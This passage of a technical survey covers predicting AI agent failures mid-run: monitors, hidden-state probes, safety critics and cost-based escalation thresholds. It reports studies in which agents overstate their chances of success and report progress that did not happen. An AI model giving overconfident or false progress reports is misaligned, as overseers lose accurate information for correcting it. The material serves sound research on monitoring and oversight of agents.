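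A separate part, α-STOP, decides at each turn whether to raise an alarm or wait. During training it receives a penalty of α for a wrong final decision and (1 − α)/T for each turn it waits, where T is the length in turns of a typical long run in that dataset. With α at 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for an error and 0.1 for waiting all T turns. With α at 0.5, the two penalties are equal. α-STOP first learns to imitate a simple threshold, then improves through reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards and penalties. It trains on many values of α, so an operator can later choose earlier or more accurate alarms without retraining it. False alarms and missed failures carry the same penalty, which would not suit an operator for whom one is much worse.

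The table shows each method's highest accuracy at any setting, regardless of how late its alarms came. The language-model judge is the best of three leading models, each asked at every turn to estimate the chance of failure.

| Dataset | Telling turns | Position of first | Naive prediction | Combined prediction | Combined, with α-STOP | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% | 70% | 81% | 87% | 87% |
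| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% | 69% | 80% | 81% | 73% |
| Persuasion to donate | 9.0% | 59% | 65% | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| AppWorld (agents using apps) | 11.3% | 63% | 75% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 9.5% | 69% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 97% |

Evidence from telling turns improved predictions most on tasks where such turns were rarest. On appointment booking, the naive prediction barely improved on always predicting success, which would be right about 67% of the time. The persuasion results are uncertain because there were only 102 test conversations.

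α-STOP's accuracy was close to the judge's on three of the datasets. Its advantage there was timing: on all five datasets it had the best overall combination of accuracy and earliness. It was also far cheaper. Asking GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents per turn and took about three to four seconds. The trained monitor was 1,103 to 3,749 times cheaper and 31 to 106 times faster. For a customer-support conversation of the median length, 53 turns, that is about a dollar compared with a twenty-fifth of a cent. The judge needs no past runs from the same setting, though, while the smallest training set for the monitor had 813 conversations.

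These results do not rule out the task-difficulty shortcut, because the monitor could gain accuracy by recognising a hard task or a weak model. The AppWorld test set has only one run for each pairing of its 168 tasks with seven models of very different strength, so nobody can check how well the monitor separates good and bad runs of the same task.

### When the evidence arrives late

How much warning a monitor can give depends on when the telling turns occur. In a customer-support conversation of median length, the first would come at about turn 39, leaving 14 turns to act. In an appointment-booking conversation of median length, 23 turns, only about four would remain. If a supervisor needs ten turns to read the conversation and take over, an alarm that waits for this evidence would come too late in appointment booking.

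Turning up the sensitivity helps only if there are earlier signs of trouble to detect. When Baidya and colleagues used only the revealing turns, accuracy was higher than with the combined prediction on every dataset, but the alarms came so late that the overall balance between accuracy and earliness was worse. The naive prediction rose earlier but was less accurate. An operator who needs a long lead time must therefore accept more errors, find a faster remedy or record something that reveals the trouble sooner.

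Useful evidence may appear earlier in a run than the ratings suggest. The language models rated each turn's relevance to the failure with access to the whole run, so they might have given a faint early sign a low rating. But such signs would also be harder for a monitor to use.

Slow drift poses a different problem, because there may be no single step that reveals it. The disk that fills by 0.8 points a day gives the same small amount of evidence every day. Multiple-instance learning can still work if each "instance" includes enough history to show the trend, as Janakiraman's did. Baidya and colleagues' monitor receives at most the 20 most recent turns at a time, so it could miss a trend that spans hundreds of steps.

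### Passing risk back from later states

The methods above learn from complete runs. Reinforcement learning offers a way to learn from pieces of them. A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance of eventual failure if an agent takes a given action now and then carries on as usual. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train it with the recursion

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

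Here s and a are the current state and action, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount of at most 1. I(s) is 1 if s is already a failure and 0 otherwise. If nothing has failed yet, the current risk is γ times the average risk one step later.

Suppose the nightly purge of old logs has just timed out. In past records, somebody switches the purge off the next day in 10% of such cases, and the system returns to normal in the other 90%. The disk eventually fills up in 60% of cases where the purge is off and in 1% of normal cases. Ignoring the discount, the risk after a timeout is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7%. The critic can work this out even if the company has never recorded a complete sequence from timeout to full disk, because it can combine records of timeouts with separate records of what happened when the purge was off. This makes the approach attractive for rare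 failures that have common precursors.

The discount makes training more stable but lowers the critic's estimates for distant failures. If the disk is certain to fill in 41 days and γ is 0.9 per day, the estimate today is 0.9⁴¹, or 1.3%. With γ at 0.99, it is 66%. An operator who reads the output as a plain probability would badly underestimate the risk of slow failures.

The estimate also depends on how the agent behaved in the training data. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the records include reckless behaviour from early in training, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore use the critic to block any action whose estimated risk is too high, and train it on the resulting behaviour. In tests on navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, agents that had learned a critic in a setting where failures were acceptable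 had fewer accidents on new tasks than agents trained with earlier methods. An agent deciding whether to escalate needs to know the chance of failure if nobody steps in, so training on records in which people often rescued it would make the critic's estimate too low.

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses a critic's risk estimate to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over, which is close to an escalation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates the risk. This makes missed failures less likely, but it would cause more false alarms if each high estimate interrupted a person.

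### States from which failure is unavoidable

A car is 70 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. The speed is normal for a motorway, the brakes work and nothing has touched the car, yet it will hit the wall at nearly 8 metres per second even if the driver brakes now. The driver could have stopped in time by braking one-sixth of a second earlier.

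Reachability analysis looks for the boundary between these two situations. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, negative if the system has failed. In the simplest case, without outside disturbances, the value of a state is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \min\Big(g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

For the car, g is the distance to the wall, and V is the distance minus 75 metres. The driver can avoid the crash at 80 metres, where V is +5, but not at 70 metres, where V is −5. The full method in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes worst-case disturbances.

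This gives a precise deadline for a warning. If the driver takes a second to react, the car covers 30 metres before it starts braking, so the warning has to come at least 105 metres from the wall. For the database, the deadline is 30 days before the disk fills.

A safety critic estimates how likely a failure is, while reachability analysis determines whether it can still be avoided. An alarm should depend on both. If the driver is asleep 120 metres from the wall, a crash is very likely but still avoidable, so the alarm should sound. At 70 metres it is too late to prevent the crash, though a warning might still reduce the harm. If the driver is alert at 120 metres, an alarm would be a nuisance.

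The calculation is exact for a car with two variables, but it quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. If each variable takes 100 values, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore use reinforcement learning to approximate the answer. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this approach takes many samples, and its most common discounted version does not give the exact value. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) warns that a set of states that is only approximately safe cannot be treated as safe.

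An agent working on a codebase has no equations of motion or short list of variables. The nearest equivalent is the method Shen and colleagues used, which was to rerun the agent from successive points. This let them certify a "point of no return" in some failed runs. That point is specific to the agent, since a person or a stronger model might still have rescued the work, and escalation is worthwhile in exactly those cases.

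### Robots, and the problem of the clock

Many recent results on predicting failure during a task come from robotics. Park and colleagues trained a detector by comparing runs that were each labeled only as a success or a failure. Training pushes the highest risk score in a failed run above the highest in a successful one, so brief hesitations that the robot recovers from get lower scores. It also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it. The detector uses the robot model's internal activity as input. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on failed and successful runs, was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best earlier classifier. Its alarms came near the point where people had marked the start of the failure, so it was mostly detecting trouble that had already begun.

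Other monitors are designed to act sooner. *ActProbe* (2026) raises alarms before the failure is visible, using only the robot's commands. It checks whether successive plans agree and how large the planned movements are. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) includes the time of failure in training and sets limits on both false alarms and failures not caught early. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure because it detects departures from normal behaviour. This helps when failures are rare, but like other detectors of unusual states, it can miss failures that develop from states that look normal.

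Failure-prediction scores can be misleading because failed attempts usually last longer. A robot stops when it succeeds, while a failing robot keeps trying until time runs out. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) tested a monitor that only counts steps. In one pair of recordings, the robot succeeded after 16 steps in the first and failed after 48 in the second. The monitor was set to raise an alarm at step 24, based on other successful runs, so it judged both recordings correctly without any information about what the robot was doing.

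Li and colleagues compared this clock with FIPER, the monitor from the robot study mentioned at the start, on five tasks. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four. On one of those, pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71. In another experiment with 816 new episodes, they changed only the rule for ending an episode, and the clock's score rose from 0.50 to 0.97.

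The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that deducts points for late alarms. But when Li and colleagues looked only at attempts still running a quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. They conclude that useful warning of the start of a failure has not yet been shown.

The same shortcut may affect language-model agents. The AppWorld agents in the study by Baidya and colleagues stopped when they finished or after 50 interactions, and the monitor received the elapsed time as an input. Elapsed time is a legitimate clue, but a supervisor learns from an alarm based on it only that the run is taking a while. A fairer test would compare runs of the same task, by the same agent, that are still going at the same step. This takes many repeated runs, because the test needs both successes and failures.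 In three large collections studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, only 22% to 28% of task-model pairings included both.

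## Reading early signs from a model's internal activity and stated confidence

Most of the monitors described so far use what an agent does and observes. Monitors could also use the internal activity of the language model that runs the agent, or the agent's own estimate of its chances of success. Either might show signs of trouble before the agent's behaviour does.

### What a linear probe does

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long, known as a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns one of these lists into a probability:

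$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose h is just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1), and b is −0.4. The weighted sum is 0.8, adding b gives 0.4, and the formula converts this to a probability of about 60%.

To train a probe to predict failure, researchers save hidden states from past runs, label them with the outcomes and fit the probe's parameters, w and b, without changing the language model. They keep the probe simple because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, a linear probe can show what a hidden state encodes without learning to do the task itself.

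A probe can work before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on hidden states from the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would succeed. Because these probes run before the model starts its answer, they can only be measuring how hard the question is for that model. The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer.

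### Stopping doomed runs early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop agents that were likely to fail. They tested three small models in two text environments: TextCraft, where the agent crafts an item from a multi-step recipe, and WebShop, where it finds and buys a product that matches a request. Each model had 800 runs in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

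A separate probe for each of the first six rounds used the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to estimate the chance that the run would fail. On TextCraft, the first-round probes for the two Qwen models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. A comparison monitor that used only outward signs, such as error messages, output length and the probability of the chosen tokens, was barely better than chance in the first round. It became informative around round three or four, by which point over a third of the runs had finished.

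The early signal was weak or absent in some cases. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.59 in the first round, though it reached 0.90 by the third. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance for two rounds.

Ruan and colleagues measure safety by "recall", the share of eventually successful runs that the monitor leaves to finish. We call this success recall to distinguish it from the share of failures caught. A monitor that never stops anything has a success recall of 100% and catches no failures. A target of 90% allows a monitor to wrongly stop up to one in ten runs that would have succeeded.

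The table shows the share of generated tokens saved. The savings include tokens from good runs that the monitor stopped by mistake.

| Environment | Model | Best single check, 90% target | Six checks, 90% target | Six checks, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
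| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These monitors combined hidden states with outward signs, but a probe on hidden states alone did equally well. Monitors using only outward signs did worse. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at the 95% target, they saved 9.9% of tokens, compared with 41.6% for the probe.

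### Why repeated checks need a shared budget

A good run has to pass every check, so false stops accumulate. If two checks each let through 98% of good runs, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs but only 96% when they stop different ones. Six such checks could let through as few as 88%.

Ruan and colleagues therefore give each round its own budget, the minimum share of good runs that its check must let continue. There are six possible budgets, from 85% to 100%, and a budget of 100% switches the check off, so the six rounds have 6⁶, or 46,656, possible combinations. For each combination, they set the thresholds on one group of tasks and simulate the whole sequence on another. They keep the combinations whose success recall is at least two percentage points above the target, choose the one that saves the most tokens, and test it on the remaining 60% of tasks. If no combination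 qualifies, the monitor stops nothing.

The search can allocate more of its budget to the rounds where the signal is strongest. Checking earlier saves more tokens, but on WebShop the probes weren't useful until after a round or two. Giving every round the same budget saved no more than 8.3% of tokens in any of the six pairings.

The two-point margin is there because the best of 46,656 combinations will have scored well partly by luck. In one test, up to 12 of 20 repetitions missed the target without the margin, and at most four did with it. Average success recall was within 2.4 points of the target in all the main experiments, but this isn't guaranteed.

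A guarantee requires fresh data. The operator fixes the monitor, runs it on new cases and counts how many of the n successful runs survive. If the true success recall were ρ, all n would survive by luck with probability ρⁿ. To certify ρ with 95% confidence, that probability can be at most 0.05, so

$$\rho \le 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the best case, because it assumes that the monitor stops none of the n runs. With 114 successes, the highest rate that can be certified is about 97.4%. Certifying 98% requires 149 successes, and certifying 99% requires 299, which rises to 473 if the monitor wrongly stops one of them. A better probe doesn't lower the minimum, since it applies even to a monitor that stops nothing.

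The same arithmetic limits what a company can promise about catching failures. The company with 1,000 runs of its database agent has 900 successes, enough to certify a success recall of up to 99.7% if it used none of them for training. But it has only 100 failures, so even if a monitor caught every one, the company could not certify that it catches more than 97% of failures. Both figures assume that future runs resemble past ones.

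The method worked much less well on ALFWorld's household tasks. The probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.815, but with a 95% target for success recall, the monitor saved only 10.7% of tokens and average recall fell slightly short at 94.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few successful runs for setting thresholds, and the monitor saved 2.4% of its tokens. Ruan and colleagues regard this as failing safely, because the monitor avoids stopping successful runs when data are scarce. But an operator who wants warnings would get very few about the agent that fails most.

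### Hard tasks and bad runs

Ruan and colleagues never tested a probe on a task it had seen in training. This prevents the probe from memorising tasks, but it could still take the task-difficulty shortcut and recognise a hard one. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why an ordinary AUROC can't settle the matter by splitting it into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{between}}$$

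Here λ is the share of comparisons that are between attempts at the same problem. If each of the 100 TextCraft tasks had four successes and four failures, λ would be only 1%. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero.

Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicted, after a reasoning model's first four tokens, whether its answer would be correct. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original result, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496, no better than guessing. In a separate test on two small models, with the analysis fixed in advance, adding early internal signals to a prediction based on the question raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

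Those were maths problems. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran a similar test on coding agents, using ten attempts at each of 500 tasks by two open models. They trained probes on hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROCs were 0.513 and 0.509 for the two models. For one model, the data ruled out anything above about 0.55.

Probes of the hidden states could identify which code repository the agent was working on almost perfectly and estimate the length of the run very accurately. When the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome, the same procedure found it immediately. So the hidden states seem to have contained little information about whether a particular run would fail.

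This doesn't refute *Doomed from the Start*, because nobody has repeated the comparison on TextCraft or WebShop. In the study that made the comparison, behaviour-based monitors separated good and bad runs better for weaker agents, and Ruan and colleagues used small ones. Their data already contain several attempts at each task, so repeating the comparison would be easy. The token savings are real, but they may come mostly from recognising tasks the agent can't do. If so, they would support handing over a hard task at the start more than interrupting a run that has begun to go wrong.

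### What agents predict about their own success

Probes need access to the model's hidden states. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have that access, but they can still ask the agent how likely it is to succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave 499 programming tasks to ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked them after every tool call how confident they were of succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

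The Sonnet models' estimates got better at separating successes from failures over the early steps, then became worse at it than they were at the start. The models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail, but by the later steps it was high on both.

Experiencing failure helped the models only partly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. The models saw the results of the jobs they accepted, but at the end all of them still predicted success more than half the time.

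Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder programming tasks. They showed a second copy of the model the record of a run up to each of three points and asked it to estimate the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
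| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell as the runs went on, but by about the same amount on runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was a poor early warning of failure. An operator who escalated whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted 97% of Claude's runs. The earlier study found the opposite trend, which may come from differences in the models, the tasks or the method. Agents in that study rated themselves, while in this one a second copy of the agent was told to look for signs of confusion.

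Asking the copy to search for bugs in the finished work reduced overconfidence. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad work, so subtracting a constant would have had much the same effect. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad work, but the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

Newer models are still overconfident in existing tests. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

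Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. The design exaggerates the gap, because choosing only problems with high estimates favors those whose chances the model overestimated. Still, the problems it resolved tended to have higher estimates than the ones it didn't.

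Agents can also err on the side of caution. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that current agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. Removing time cues from the record increased the agents' typical error in judging how long they had worked by a factor of 1.9 to 5. An agent that has to warn 30 days ahead should therefore have a clock and dated readings.

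### Confidence over a whole run

An agent's confidence can be accurate on average even when it is wrong at every point where someone might use it. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration over a run separately at each checkpoint. For example, about 70% of the runs that reach step 20 with a 70% estimate of success should succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates were 31 percentage points too high a quarter of the way through and 10 points too low three quarters of the way through.

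Some researchers look for signals in how an agent's confidence changes as it works. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens in every action, while earlier methods used only the last action. Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026) suggests tracking confidence separately for different types of action, such as searching and writing, and lowering it when a tool returns something the agent didn't expect. Mao has not yet tested this on agents. A disk usage reading of 62% probably wouldn't lower the agent's confidence, because the reading isn't unexpected.

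*The Geometry of Reasoning Failure* (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin) tracks how an agent's written reasoning moves between general plans and fine detail. The shape of this movement predicted failures on programming tasks with an AUROC of 0.89. This signal did not work on multiple-choice science questions or on reasoning by Qwen3-30B, so it would need testing for each new agent and task.

Another approach is to train the agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence c after each action. If the run succeeded, Y was 1, otherwise 0, and training rewarded the model with

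$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is p and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when c equals p. When the true chance is 30%, a model that states 0.3 receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 0.8 receives 0.54.

On ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, but it did not clearly improve among attempts at the same task. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail.

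Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where AUROC among attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, though the gain disappeared over the full run. Every attempt starts from the same observation, so the first-step gain must come from the action the agent had just chosen. This is the best evidence so far that training can make stated confidence reflect how a particular attempt is going, but it comes from one small model in one environment.

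### Trends in the outside world

Comparing attempts at the same task makes it possible to tell a hard task from a run that is going wrong, but none of these experiments distinguishes an agent's own confusion from a dangerous trend in its surroundings.

The closest study is *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It placed eight multimodal models, which take images as well as text, in simulated rooms and sometimes disrupted the task without telling them, such as by making an action have no effect or moving an object. If the task was to put a key on a table, the key might drop on the way, undoing a step the agent had already completed. The agent got no error message, but in most cases the next image and list of objects showed the change.

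Yang and colleagues had agents report at every step what had changed, how far they had got and whether they expected to succeed. The agents' forecasts of the outcome improved as the task went on, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when earlier progress was undone. These mistakes also distorted their forecasts and made those forecasts more confident. The researchers were testing whether agents noticed sudden changes that had already happened, and they asked about changes directly. A slow trend that has not yet caused harm should be harder to notice.

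The database agent's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. If asked how likely today's maintenance is to succeed, it can correctly answer 99% even though the disk will be full in 41 days. A probe has the same problem if its training labels record only whether each day's run succeeded, because every run before the disk fills counts as a success. The agent and the probe would both need to predict something like whether the database will stop accepting writes within 60 days, and the agent's history would need to include the earlier readings.

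Researchers could test this by giving an agent two histories with the same task, actions and final disk usage of 62%. In one history, disk usage has been steady for a month, and in the other it has been rising by 0.8 percentage points a day. If the probe's output and the stated confidence were the same for both, the method would be missing the trend, even if it predicted failed runs well elsewhere.

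## Deciding when a forecast justifies an alarm

Suppose a monitor estimates a 3% chance that the database will stop accepting writes within 60 days. Whether it should raise an alarm depends on how much the alarm would disrupt the person who receives it, how much damage the failure would do, and whether that person could still prevent it.

### Weighing the interruption against the loss it averts

Let p be the chance of failure if nobody steps in, L the loss from a failure, e the share of failures that a warned person prevents, and c the cost of the interruption. Staying silent costs pL on average. Escalating costs c, plus p(1 − e)L for the failures that happen anyway. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

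$$p\,e\,L > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{eL}$$

If a review costs $50, a failure costs $5,000 and warning someone prevents 80% of failures, the threshold for escalating is a failure risk of 50/(0.8 × 5,000), or 1.25%. At a 3% risk, staying silent costs $150 on average and escalating costs $80, so the agent should escalate, even though 97 out of 100 such alarms will be false.

A false alarm can cost more than the time spent checking it. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, give the example of a bank that blocks a customer's card on suspicion of fraud. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer may leave. With an extra cost f for each false alarm, the threshold becomes

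$$p > \frac{c+f}{eL+f}$$

Suppose the database agent also pauses a software release whenever it escalates, and an unnecessary pause costs $150. The threshold then rises to 4.8%, so a 3% risk no longer justifies the alarm.

The rule comes from work on when a classifier should refuse to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for refusing. If a wrong answer costs $1 and a refusal costs 10 cents, the classifier should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. An agent that forecasts trouble makes the same comparison, but uses the chance of a later failure instead of the chance that its present answer is wrong.

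Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a threshold for any set of costs for the four outcomes: correct alarm, false alarm, miss and correct silence. The threshold is A / (A + B), where A is how much more a false alarm costs than correct silence, and B is how much more a miss costs than a correct alarm. In the $50 example, A is $50 and B is $3,950, which again gives 1.25%.

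Elkan warns that people often measure the four costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset came with a cost of 0 for refusing a loan to a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although no money changes hands in either case. The equivalent mistake here would be to assign a cost of 0 to a correct alarm. The threshold would then be about 1% whether warnings prevent 80% of failures or only 10%, even though the correct threshold is 10% when they prevent only 10%.

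The probability also has to reflect how often the systems the agent watches fail. Because failures are rare, developers often train a monitor on equal numbers of failed and successful runs. If only 1% of real runs fail, an output of 50% from such a monitor means a real risk of 1%, which is below the 1.25% threshold. The output would have to be about 56% to reach the threshold. Elkan derives this correction, which assumes that only the base rate differs between the training data and real runs.

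### Waiting for more evidence

So far we have assumed that the agent must decide at once, but it can usually keep watching and decide later. Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to stop watching and act.

It is easiest to see in a short task. An agent works on a question for T steps, and at any step t it can hand the question to a stronger model. After each step it sees a sign of how the work is going, such as how uncertain it was about its last few words. It then updates b, its estimated chance of success:

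$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\text{chance of this sign in runs that succeed}}{\text{chance of this sign in runs that fail}}$$

For example, an agent that starts with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5. If it sees a sign that is 2.25 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, its odds drop to 0.67 and its chance of success to 40%.

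Let κ be the cost of each further step, γ the cost of handing over, q the chance that the stronger model succeeds, and L the loss from a wrong answer. Finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L on average, and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, handing over to a stronger model costs $15, each of the agent's 40 steps costs 20 cents, and the stronger model is right 90% of the time. The agent should then hand over if its chance of success is below 82.8% after the first step, or below 75% after the last. An agent that estimates a 60% chance after the first step would hand over.

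This threshold is called myopic because it compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of taking another look first. Suppose the agent has one step left and a 60% chance of success. Handing over now costs $25 on average. The agent could instead pay 20 cents for one more sign, which is good in 80% of the runs that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail. After a good sign, its chance of success is 86%, and finishing costs about $14 on average. After a bad sign, it hands over for $25. Checking first therefore costs $19.20 on average, including the 20 cents, which is $5.80 less than handing over now.

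The full solution works backwards from the last step. There, the agent picks the cheaper of finishing and handing over. At each earlier step, it compares handing over with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of deciding well afterwards:

$$V_t(b) = \min\big\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{\text{new}})]\big\}$$

With the penalties above, the best threshold is only 0.02 to 0.08 for most of the run because the penalty for another look is so small. It jumps to 0.75 at the end. If the penalty for each step is ten times as large, the best threshold stays near 1 until about step 20, falls to about 0.20 near step 37, and then rises again. So there is no general rule that an agent should become more or less cautious as the run goes on.

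### What happens when the estimates are wrong

A wrong estimate of b matters only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. In that case, the wrong choice between finishing and handing over costs at most L times the error in b. At the myopic threshold, the average excess cost is therefore no more than

$$L \times \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,b_{\text{estimated}} - b_{\text{true}}\,\big|$$

The same argument applies to the alarm rule, with eL in place of L. In the $50 example, eL is $4,000, so an average error of one percentage point could cost up to $40 per decision, nearly as much as a review. The actual cost is usually lower because many errors, such as mistaking a 40% risk for a 60% one, don't change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

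In a simulation of 40,000 questions with the costs above, the myopic rule handed over 68% of questions, most of them after the first step, and 93.4% of answers were right. The optimal rule handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and reduced spending on steps and handovers from $12.90 to $11.10 a question. But a single constant threshold, tuned in advance, got 95.8% right for the same $11.10, so the optimal rule's elaborate calculation added little. A rule that reacted to any one very uncertain step got 91.0% right at a similar cost, and 95.6% right for about 70 cents more a question.

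Confident mistakes did much more harm than a crude threshold. When 30% of the failing runs showed the same signs as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%, because those failing runs looked fine.

In the simulation, the signs followed the assumed equations exactly, and the stronger model was as good at hard questions as at easy ones. A small test with real models had neither simplification. It used 257 short programming tasks, of which a small coding model solved 62.3% and a larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks the small model failed, so handing over every failure would have given 83.3% accuracy. Handing over during the work reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than letting the small model finish and then handing over its least confident answers. On average, the handovers came 29%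 of the way through.

Two of the three predictions in the test plan held. Handing over early beat waiting until the end at equal cost, and the estimates separated successes from failures better as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. The third, that the advantage of handing over early shrinks as calibration gets worse, was not tested on real models. The test also used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the optimal rule would do better. It counted a token from the larger model as no more expensive than one from the smaller, which makes handing over look better than it would at real prices.

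According to Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?*, developers who let a cheap model hand tasks over to an expensive one mostly tune the threshold by experiment. Operators can instead calculate the threshold from the costs, which keeps the forecast separate from them. When the price of a review changes, they can then recompute the threshold without retraining the forecaster. Elkan recommends this approach for classifiers. *Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions* argues similarly that, for agents, the software directing the models and tools should keep track of probabilities and use them to choose actions.

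### When waiting uses up lead time

In the short task, the stronger model is as useful at step 40 as at step 1, so the only loss from waiting is the steps used in the meantime. A filling disk is different because a warning less than 30 days before the disk is full comes too late to add new storage.

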